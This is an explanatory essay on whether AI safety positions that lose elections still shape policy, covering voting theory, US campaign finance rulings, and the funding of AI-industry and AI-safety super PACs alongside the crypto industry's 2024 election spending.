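# The Political Feasibility of AI Safety Policy: Whether Positions That Cannot Win Elections Influence Outcomes

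## How a position can lose elections and still affect policy

AI safety policy consists of laws and official guidance meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Typical measures require developers to test their most capable systems, publish safety plans and report accidents. The most ambitious would stop companies from building some systems. A proposal's political feasibility is how likely a government is to adopt it and keep it in force, given the institutions, interests and opinions it faces.

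Parties sometimes enact what their defeated rivals proposed, small groups block bills that large majorities like, and officials take up ideas that never figured in a campaign. Commentators overlook this when they conclude that an AI policy has no future because a candidate who campaigned on AI lost, or because a poll shows that few people vote on the subject. Finding out how often losing positions have affected AI policy requires examining individual cases.

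### The camps and the institutions

The American fight over AI policy is mostly among three camps. AI safety advocates want binding rules on advanced AI because they think it could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. Their proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Laws usually define these by training compute, cost or developer size. Advocates argue that voluntary caution won't be enough, because a company that releases a risky model early keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger. Brad Carson, who heads the safety group Public First Action, argued in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that companies can't "just release them into the wild with no government concern."

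Accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly under light regulation, and they usually want a single set of national rules. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, they argue that AI will bring abundance, while regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China. They are therefore interested in preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, told CNBC that state AI laws are "hurting innovation."

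AI populists oppose the industry's power and its effects on jobs, electricity bills and communities, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe. According to Gage, those on the left think the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to its owners. Gage treats the populists in President Trump's movement, who distrust large technology companies for different reasons, as a separate faction. The two factions have joined in opposing data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

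The two camps agree on more than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that Leading the Future, the main accelerationist spending group, and Public First Action both back some guardrails, including protections for children online. Carson accepts that preemption would naturally come with a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, denies that the group opposes state laws as such and cites its support for New York's RAISE Act, but the group backed the act only after the governor had negotiated a weaker version.

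A few American political procedures recur in these disputes. A party's voters choose its nominee in a primary, and the nominees then compete in the general election, usually in November. Where one party always wins the general election, the primary effectively decides who takes office, though far fewer people vote in it. A governor can veto, or refuse to approve, a bill that the state legislature has passed, and lawmakers then usually need a two-thirds vote to enact it. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to executive agencies. It needs no vote, but it cannot repeal a statute, and a successor can withdraw it.

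Super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits handle much of the money. A super PAC is a political committee that may not give to candidates but may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordination with any candidate or party. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some election work, generally without naming its donors.

### What "cannot win elections" can mean

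Sometimes a position is said to lose elections because its candidates lose. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who helped lead the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI regulation, so a defeat like this doesn't show what they thought of it.

The phrase "cannot win elections" can also mean that most people oppose the position itself. Referendums are the clearest evidence of this because voters decide each question separately. By Gage's count, nearly all the local data center measures on ballots in November 2026 went against the industry.

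A position can also lose elections because hardly anyone bases their vote on it, even though most people favor it. Such a position lacks what political scientists call salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, as distinct from what the voter thinks about it. A popular position with low salience can be a liability, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 70,000 of them favor a rule requiring companies to test frontier models before release. Only 3% of those supporters, or 2,100 people, would choose a candidate because of the rule. Among the 30,000 opponents, 10%, or 3,000 people, would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry. Without the issue, each of these two groups would split evenly between the candidates, and Candidate A would beat Candidate B by 50,400 votes to 49,600. If A endorses the rule and B opposes it, A gains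 1,050 of the rule's supporters from B and loses 1,500 of its opponents to B. A then loses the election by 49,950 votes to 50,050, even though 70% of voters favor the rule.

More generally, let *s* be the share of voters who favor a rule, *p* the fraction of supporters who vote on it and *q* the fraction of opponents who do. If the people on each side who vote on the rule would otherwise split evenly between the candidates, endorsing it gains votes only when *s* × *p* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *q*. At 70% support, endorsing the rule stops gaining votes once opponents are about 2.3 times as likely as supporters to vote on it.

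In Hill's (2022) theory of elections, candidates sometimes side with an intense minority over a less intense majority because they can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely. Voters signal their intensity by volunteering, contributing and speaking out. Hill does not consider this a failure of democracy, since a politician who gives weight to how much people care is still representing them.

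Minorities can also pool their votes. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, describes a case in which 80% of voters side with one party on each issue, but the other party wins 60% of the vote. This can happen if three groups, each a fifth of the electorate, each care about a different issue and all vote for the party that promises them what they want on it. Polling on each issue separately would not reveal this.

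Salience can change, and for AI it probably has. Gage reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of them would surely have voted the same way regardless, so their answers are weaker evidence of salience than changed votes would be.

### What Downs and Kingdon predict

Two theories, one about votes and one about timing, differ on when a losing position should matter. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumes that parties want office for its income, prestige and power, and "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes." Downs places voters on a scale from 0 to 100. If most voters are near the middle, parties that start at 25 and 75 both move toward 50, because each gains more votes in the center than it loses when voters at its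 own end stay home. If voters cluster at the two ends, the parties move apart.

By the same logic, a party will soon imitate a rival's vote-winning ideology, although Downs adds that voters punish a party that drops its old commitments too suddenly, because it looks unreliable. So a losing candidate's policy should survive if the winner believes it will win votes, and vanish if the defeat showed that it won't.

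Downs argues that majorities have less influence when learning about policy takes time and effort. One vote almost never decides an election, so most citizens have no good reason to study policy, and Downs calls their ignorance rational. The government then gives extra weight to people with an intense interest, who are more likely to base their vote on a single policy, and to people with the resources to persuade others. Lobbying adds to this imbalance because people usually earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many products, so they have far more reason to become expert in the rules governing their own industry than in those governing any product they buy. Downs concludes that democratic governments usually favor producers over consumers, even when consumers outnumber them.

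For AI, that implies that developers should tend to beat the general public on any provision too technical to make the news. But developers disagree among themselves. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has funded the safety side, and a theory about producers against consumers is much less helpful when producers are on both sides.

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is mostly about timing. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, sets out his framework, in which three streams run more or less independently. The first contains the problems competing for officials' attention, the second the solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the third the political circumstances, such as the national mood. An issue reaches the agenda when someone joins the three during a policy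 window, an often brief opportunity. Kingdon called the people who invest time and energy in joining them policy entrepreneurs.

On this account, a proposal can sit unused for years and then advance within weeks if somebody has kept a workable version ready. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave," and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes the image to mean that entrepreneurs' surroundings matter more than their efforts. An advocate whose bill on AI accidents fails may already have done the useful part of the work by drafting it, if an accident follows.

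Kingdon's framework has two weaknesses as a guide to AI cases. First, it originally explained how issues reach the agenda, which is an earlier stage than enactment. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" only for the point when a government chooses one idea over competing alternatives and formally makes it policy. Second, the framework is loose enough to fit almost any story after the event, and the idea of an open window explains nothing if every success counts as proof of one. DeLeo and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that analysts use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions.

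The theories differ on what should come just before a policy change. Downs would look for a shift in votes, or in what politicians expect of voters. Kingdon would look for an event that made a problem urgent, whether or not the polls had moved.

### The routes from defeat to influence

The most direct route is position adoption, in which a winning politician or party takes up a losing rival's policy. This follows from Downs, because the winner has an incentive to absorb the loser's supporters before the next election. The less the winner gives up by adopting the policy, the more worthwhile adoption is. This may be the best hope for a popular, low-salience rule. Few voters will reward the winner for adopting it, but few will object unless an organized opponent fights it.

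An advocate can also shape the agenda without winning anything. Legislators mostly react to texts that others bring them, and the next sponsor can reuse a defeated bill's definitions and thresholds and see which objections proved serious. Kingdon's framework gives this route the most weight, because advocates who already have a draft are at an advantage when a policy window opens.

A movement needs much less support to block a bill than to pass one. A bill in Congress normally has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a group that could never pass a law may still be able to stop one at a single step. This favors whoever prefers current law, which on AI depends on the level of government. Accelerationists benefit when a state safety bill fails, while safety advocates and populists benefit when Congress fails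 to preempt existing state laws. By July 2026, congressional Republicans had tried and failed several times to pass preemption, according to CNBC.

A losing position can also change what counts as moderate, though this is harder to observe. It does so by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. A demand to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might make mandatory testing look like a sensible compromise, or it might make everyone who worries about AI look unreasonable. Social scientists call either outcome a radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. Experiments have tested which of the two occurs.

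Access to officials depends very little on winning elections. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman ran a field experiment in which a political organization sought meetings with congressional offices on behalf of members who had donated to campaigns. The organization told some offices, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors. People described as donors got meetings more readily than those described as ordinary constituents, though they were not famous and did not mention very large gifts. The experiment did not track what officials did after the meetings, so it shows an effect on access but not on policy.

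Expertise also helps groups influence policy. Downs points out that few people can become expert in more than one or two areas of policy, so only a handful of specialists lobby in any given area, and their returns can be very high because they are few. This favors small groups of specialists, a description that fits many AI safety advocates and the industry's lobbyists equally well.

Finally, politicians may change course because they fear that an interest group will fund their opponent. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model groups that can make this threat. If the candidate gives way, the group doesn't have to spend the money. Because threatened contributions that are never made don't appear in spending totals, the model helps to explain why interest groups spend so little on campaigns compared with the value of the policies at stake.

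A super PAC can make the same kind of threat through independent expenditures. It does not need to win every race, since an expensive attack on one legislator warns the others, but repeated losses should eventually make the threat less credible. Successful threats are hard to study because they leave almost no evidence, and a legislator who quietly drops a bill out of fear looks much like one who lost interest in it.

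### Telling influence from coincidence

Groups readily take credit for policy, and they could use the routes just described to claim influence after nearly any defeat. A fair test of each case establishes what the camp demanded, whether it won the vote or the race, what policy followed, and what best explains that policy without giving the camp any credit.

In another invented case, a state legislator demands yearly outside audits of frontier developers, runs for Congress on the idea and loses. A year later, the state requires developers to publish safety plans. This policy is weaker than the demand, which limits how much credit the campaign deserves. Lawmakers may instead have copied a neighboring state, or the companies may have had no reason to resist because they already published such plans. The case that the campaign influenced the law is stronger if the law reuses wording from the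 legislator's audit bill, if the winner changed position soon after the campaign, or if similar states without such a campaign passed no such requirement.

When a group opposes a bill and the bill fails, it may have failed anyway. Most bills do, so a group that opposes many of them will appear to win often even if it does nothing to stop them.

Electoral wins, like losses, can be misleading evidence of a group's influence. Two populist super PACs targeted ten candidates in the November 2026 general election, and all ten lost. But most of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. Gage, who reports these results, warns that the effect of the super PACs' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

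## What the Supreme Court's rulings on political spending allow

Super PACs exist because of court rulings on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. Most of the largest gifts to AI super PACs came from wealthy individuals, who have had the right to spend their own money on elections since 1976. That right predates Citizens United v. FEC, the 2010 decision on corporate spending that critics usually blame for super PACs.

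### Buckley and Bellotti

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress capped what people could give to candidates and what they could spend on elections. An individual could give a candidate up to $1,000 per election. Someone acting independently of any candidate could spend up to $1,000 a year on ads for or against one. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions but struck down the limits on spending under the First Amendment.

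The Court reasoned that reaching a large audience costs money, so a cap on spending directly reduces how much a person can say. A cap on contributions restricts speech less, because a contribution only signals support for a candidate and the donor remains free to speak independently. A large contribution can also buy a favor, which gives the government a reason to limit it. The Court thought independent spending much less likely to buy a favor, since the candidate has not arranged it and may not find it helpful.

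In Buckley, the justices also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make political influence more equal. The government therefore cannot cap a few investors' spending on the grounds that they are drowning out the public on AI.

Buckley also distinguished ads that expressly urge a vote from ads that only discuss a candidate, and nonprofits still rely on that distinction. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026), a nonprofit can praise or criticize a named candidate's record on AI, and if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," it need only report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

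First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978) extended protection for political spending to companies, though only in referendums. Massachusetts barred corporations from spending on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business, and several banks and companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. The Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that the public's interest in hearing an argument does not depend on whether a corporation makes it, and that referendums do not carry the risk of corrupting candidates. A data center developer can therefore spend without limit against a local ballot measure, and could still do so if the Court overturned Citizens United.

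### The two rulings of 2010

Bellotti left open whether corporations could spend on candidate elections. Federal law still barred them from using their general funds for independent ads urging a vote for or against a candidate. They could pay for such ads only through a separate political committee, funded by voluntary donations from people such as employees and shareholders. Companies still form these committees because the committees can give directly to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), it will give to both parties and can take at most $5,000 a year from each employee.

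Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer its film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. The Court held, 5–4, that the government cannot restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. It also said that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. Corporations and unions could then spend without limit on independent ads. The Court kept the ban on corporate contributions to candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules.

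Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington decided SpeechNow.org v. FEC. A group wanted to pool its members' money for independent ads, but federal law limited each person's gifts to such a group to $5,000 a year. All nine judges agreed that the limit was unconstitutional for groups that make only independent expenditures. They reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts that fund only that spending. The government never asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, soon confirmed that these groups could also take unlimited corporate money, and they became known as super PACs.

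### How the Court narrowed corruption

Once preventing corruption was the only accepted reason for a limit, most cases depended on how the Court defined corruption. In McCutcheon v. FEC (2014), an Alabama businessman challenged a cap on the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and committees over two years. The cap let a donor give the maximum to nine candidates but not to a tenth. The Court struck it down, 5–4. The lead opinion reasoned that if the full amount did not corrupt any of the first nine, the government could not explain why it would corrupt the tenth. It defined corruption as quid pro quo, meaning money in exchange for an official act, and excluded gratitude and easier access.

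In FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate (2022), the Court struck down, 6–3, a federal limit on how campaigns repay loans from their own candidates. The law let a campaign use no more than $250,000 of the contributions it received after an election for this purpose. Senator Cruz sued after lending his campaign $260,000. The Court ruled that the limit discouraged candidates from funding their own speech and that the government had not shown that the limit prevented quid pro quo deals.

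In National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) v. FEC, decided 6–3 on June 30, 2026, the Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. It had upheld those limits in 2001, partly because they curbed donors' undue influence on officeholders. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court recognized "only one legitimate governmental interest for restricting campaign finances," which is preventing quid pro quo corruption or its appearance.

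The government also argued that a donor could evade the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished. The Court answered that existing rules deal with this. The law counts a gift to a party that is earmarked for a particular candidate against the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend.

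The *NRSC* ruling does little for a donor who wants to give $25 million. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that limits on contributions by individuals and political committees remain, so a donor can still give a national party only a capped amount each year. It also notes that the rules against coordination between super PACs and candidates remain. Skadden, another law firm, predicts in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) that parties will attract more money but that super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups will remain popular.

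The majority's narrow definition of corruption rests on the view that, in ordinary politics, donors support candidates who agree with them and elected officials listen to their supporters. By this reasoning, a rule against influence or gratitude would condemn much of representative government and give judges no clear place to stop. An exchange of money for an official act is easier to identify.

Dissenting justices have answered that corruption includes more than the sale of a particular vote. In Citizens United, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the difference between selling a vote and selling access is "a matter of degree, not kind." Justice Stephen Breyer argued in McCutcheon that the First Amendment also protects the link between public opinion and government action, and that large donations can break that link. In Cruz, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that money repaying a winning candidate's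 loan to the campaign comes too late to pay for campaign speech and goes to the politician personally.

Suppose an investor gives $25 million to a super PAC that backs candidates who favor preemption, and the winners vote for preemption. The majority would see legislators keeping their promises. The dissenters would ask whether the legislators voted that way to keep the money coming, which outsiders can rarely find out. The Court's definition of corruption also leaves out the threats that Chamon and Kaplan modeled. A super PAC that threatens to attack anyone who sponsors an AI bill offers legislators no payment, so there is no exchange as the Court defines it.

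### Who paid Leading the Future

Journalists disagree about whether the largest gifts to Leading the Future came from people or from a company. NOTUS wrote that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each "personally gave" $12.5 million in 2025, but also listed their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, among the donors. When the pair planned to support Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, by contrast, Fortune (2024) reported that the money would come from them and not from the firm.

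Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for 2025, shows that the first gift, of $25 million, came from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, a company tied to the firm, on August 22, 2025. Below that entry, the filing attributes half of the money to each of the firm's two founders, with the label "partnership attribution." Under FEC rules, a limited liability company taxed as a partnership is not treated as a corporation, and its gifts also count as gifts by its partners, so the founders count as donors along with the company. All three entries describe the same $25 million, so adding them up would count it twice.

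The founders gave another $25 million in February 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributes this gift to the firm and its founders, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the whole $50 million under the two founders' names.

The 2025 filing lists individual contributions of $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The only other contribution it lists is $100,000 from a corporation, the AI search company Perplexity.

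Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total. But Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had no plans to give more. He had described the first gift as personal, and OpenAI had announced that no outside political group represented it. Employees nevertheless criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and some pledged money to a rival super PAC, which credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal. Whether or not that pressure was decisive, no campaign finance rule prevented the second $25 million donation.

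The network's published totals also differ. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million, but that figure included nonprofits, and the main super PAC's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes $125 million to FEC filings. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of those filings from late in the campaign, finds $80.8 million across the network's super PACs. The $80.8 million figure fits the individual gifts better, since Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans account for $75 million of it.

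Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups. Koltai found that by early November it had sent $20 million to Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. Think Big promoted a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future also gave $500,000 in 2025 to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in its network.

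### Anthropic's conditional gifts

On the safety side, by contrast, the central body is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which funds three super PACs. Koltai's figures show that it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which is for Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which is for Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First, or $24.3 million in all. The public can see these payments but not who funded Public First Action, whereas its opponents' largest donors are easier to identify.

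Anthropic is the best-known exception because it announced its own gifts. In February 2026, it said it would contribute $20 million to support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer, a publication about AI politics, later reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that the company had barred use of the money in federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When it gave a second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said publicly that the group may not use either gift to help or hurt candidates at any level of government.

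The condition still allows ads that mention politicians. Transformer describes one that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it may not have counted as political activity under tax law.

Anthropic's money can also help Public First Action's election work indirectly. Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4) nonprofit from making candidate politics its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay below half. Because Anthropic is covering other costs, the group can also save those donors' money for elections.

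Transformer suggested that without Anthropic's money for elections, Public First Action might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger." At the time, the allied super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. The later transfers and the group's fundraising weaken the charge. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Transformer also noted that confusion about Anthropic's money probably helped the group. Politicians who believed the money would pay for ads had a reason to take the safety side seriously, even though it could not.

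Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a separate donation, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The conditions on the company's donations do not apply to his.

### If the Court overturned only Citizens United

Reformers often propose reversing Citizens United. The table shows what would probably happen to the main gifts described above if the Court did so, restoring the old ban on corporate election spending but leaving its other rulings alone.

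| Money | Who gave it | Rulings it relies on | After a narrow reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million to Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, at least half of it through a company | Buckley, SpeechNow | Continues |
| $25 million to Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman | Buckley, SpeechNow | Continues |
| $100,000 to Leading the Future | Perplexity, a corporation | Citizens United, SpeechNow | Stops |
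| $1 million to Public First's super PAC | Dario Amodei | Buckley, SpeechNow | Continues |
| $24.3 million to three super PACs | Public First Action, a nonprofit | Citizens United, SpeechNow | Probably stops in this form |
| $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic, a corporation | Mostly none, since it cannot fund election work | Mostly continues |

Leading the Future would lose $100,000 of the $75.1 million listed, and if the law ever treated the founders' company as a corporation, they could donate personally instead. The safety side would have a bigger problem, because Public First Action's transfers would count as corporate money if, like most such nonprofits, it is incorporated. Before 2010, the Court exempted some nonprofits formed to promote political ideas, but only if they took no money from business corporations, and Anthropic's gifts would probably disqualify Public First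 Action. Its other donors could still give directly to the super PACs, which would have to name them.

Some ads that Anthropic can fund today might also become illegal. The old law barred corporations from paying for certain broadcast ads that named a candidate shortly before an election, even if the ads avoided words like "vote for." By 2010 the Court had narrowed that ban to ads that could reasonably be understood only as an appeal to vote for or against someone, so an ad asking viewers to call a congressman might remain legal.

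A broader reversal that rejected the premise that independent spending cannot corrupt would remove SpeechNow's main support. SpeechNow might survive anyway, because in 2008, before Citizens United, another federal appeals court relied on Buckley to strike down a North Carolina cap on similar gifts. If SpeechNow were overturned, the $5,000 annual cap still in the federal statute would apply again. Under that cap, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future at most $40,000 in total over 2025 and 2026.

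Each of them could still buy $25 million of ads on their own, because Buckley protects an individual's own spending. They would lose the ability to pool unlimited sums. Pooling lets a few donors share staff and strategy and fund separate brands for each party's voters. Capping what they spend as individuals would require the Court to overturn part of Buckley or the country to amend the Constitution.

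### The payments to two Delaware companies

The Court has upheld disclosure rules since Buckley, and it relied on them in NRSC. Federal law also requires super PACs to report the names of the companies they pay, and the main legal complaint against Leading the Future's network concerns that requirement. Campaign Legal Center, which filed the complaint, accuses American Mission and Think Big of using shell companies to conceal how they spend their money in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

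By the time of the May 5, 2026 complaint, Think Big had reported paying more than $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had reported paying more than $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both LLCs registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses.

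Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that new companies with no public presence could not be supplying such a wide range of services themselves, and must be passing the work to established firms. Those firms may want to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or may fear losing clients in one party if they are seen working for both. The argument is plausible but unproven, and Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

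The payments have grown since the complaint. The widely repeated figure of more than $30 million comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes that analysis, lists $21.3 million from Think Big and $17.4 million from American Mission, for a total of $38.7 million.

The complaint may go without a ruling for years. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. In May, NOTUS reported that the agency had been short of four for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. It was still short in late October, according to Bot Mutiny. So no federal agency can currently enforce the disclosure that the Court treats as a safeguard against corruption.

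### Attempts to get around the rulings

In November 2024, Maine's voters approved a cap on contributions to super PACs. The law, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine describes it, bars anyone from giving a political committee more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates. Two committees sued, and the court permanently blocked the law in July 2025. The court held that Citizens United rules out such caps, according to *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported the challengers.

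The measure's supporters wanted a lawsuit because they hope to bring the question to the Supreme Court. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose group Equal Citizens helped propose the cap, argues that SpeechNow does not follow from Citizens United. Even if a super PAC spends independently of a candidate, a donor could still privately promise the candidate a large gift to the super PAC in return for a favor. Equal Citizens (2025) adds in a brief that the Supreme Court has consistently accepted contribution limits as a way to prevent quid pro quo corruption.

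Lessig's argument has the advantage of accepting the Court's own narrow definition, but NRSC has made it harder to win. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion describes super PACs as having "a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money" (Davis, 2026, *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine’s ongoing legal battle*). The challengers' lawyers told the appeals court that this sentence ended the case. Lessig replied that they were confusing limits on spending with limits on contributions. The sentence does not formally settle the dispute, since NRSC was about parties, but it suggests that a majority of the Court already accepts SpeechNow. In July 2026 the appeals court in Boston was preparing to hear argument.

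Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs covers only state and local races, but a Supreme Court ruling upholding it would remove the legal basis for unlimited gifts nationwide.

Proposals in Montana and Hawaii rely on corporate law instead. States create corporations and decide what powers they have, so supporters argue that a state can decline to grant the power to spend on elections. Justice William Rehnquist argued similarly in his Bellotti dissent that a business corporation has only the rights its creator gives it and those incidental to its purpose. The majority disagreed, however, and courts may well treat withdrawing a power to speak as a ban on speech.

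Even if the idea succeeded, it would have much the same gap as a narrow reversal of Citizens United. It could stop a company like Perplexity from giving to a super PAC that works on elections in those states, but it could not stop individuals like Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, because a state does not grant people their powers.

### What the rulings leave undecided

None of these cases is about lobbying. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their activity but does not cap what companies spend on lobbying. A company barred from paying for campaign ads could still hire people to help draft a bill. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes lobbying as a long-established way for money to influence policy once the winners take office. The report, which argues for overturning the whole legal framework, says that AI companies, executives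 and investors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits to elect candidates who favor their policies. It counts Anthropic among those donors, although the company's gifts to Public First Action cannot legally be used for that purpose.

The rulings also do not establish that election spending works. The majority in Citizens United reasoned that a company that pays to persuade voters concedes that voters have the final say. Koltai found that the AI super PACs' ads often do not mention AI. A viewer persuaded by an ad about Trump has not expressed an opinion on frontier models, but the candidate who benefits may know who paid for the ad and why.

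The rulings are also neutral between the two sides' policies. They protect ads for mandatory testing as fully as ads for preemption, and Congress could enact either policy without any change in campaign finance law.

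## The crypto industry's 2024 campaign and what money buys

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on congressional elections, although hardly any voters were choosing candidates based on cryptocurrency. It got the result it wanted in four of the five races where it spent the most, and in 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future's main donors as drawing on that success. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund both campaigns, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, was the crypto group's spokesman.

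### How Fairshake spent its money

The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, had one affiliate for Republican candidates, Defend American Jobs, and another for Democrats, Protect Progress. *Cryptobros United*, a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes this kind of spending, lists $23 million in early contributions from the crypto exchange Coinbase and $1 million from its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, who told a reporter that "money moves the needle."

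Published totals differ, as they do for Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* (2024), a tally of official filings, finds that crypto committees raised more than $175 million and spent more than $133 million. Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024) explains one higher figure, $202 million, which counted some gifts made in cryptocurrency twice. These were the committees' largest efforts in Citation Needed's tally:

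| Candidate | Race | Crypto committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (Republican) | Ohio, Senate | $40.1 million in support | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (Democrat) | Michigan, Senate | $10.0 million in support | Won |
| Katie Porter (Democrat) | California, Senate | $10.0 million against | Lost the primary |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Arizona, Senate | $10.0 million in support | Won |
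| Dan Helmer (Democrat) | Virginia, House | $4.0 million in support | Lost the primary |

Porter was the first big target. She had voted against bills the industry liked, and Fairshake reportedly expected her to side with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of crypto. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024), Fairshake's ads attacked her integrity. Public Citizen found that they did not mention cryptocurrency, regulation or technology policy. When Porter complained after her defeat about billionaires' attack ads, Vlasto replied, "Thank you, Katie Porter, for giving Fairshake credit for your loss."

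In Ohio, the industry targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had accused crypto companies of playing down fraud. Defend American Jobs supported Brown's opponent, Moreno, and spent virtually all of the $40.1 million between mid-August and mid-September, according to Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the ads named neither crypto nor Brown. One promised that Moreno would support Donald Trump's economic agenda and deal with the border.

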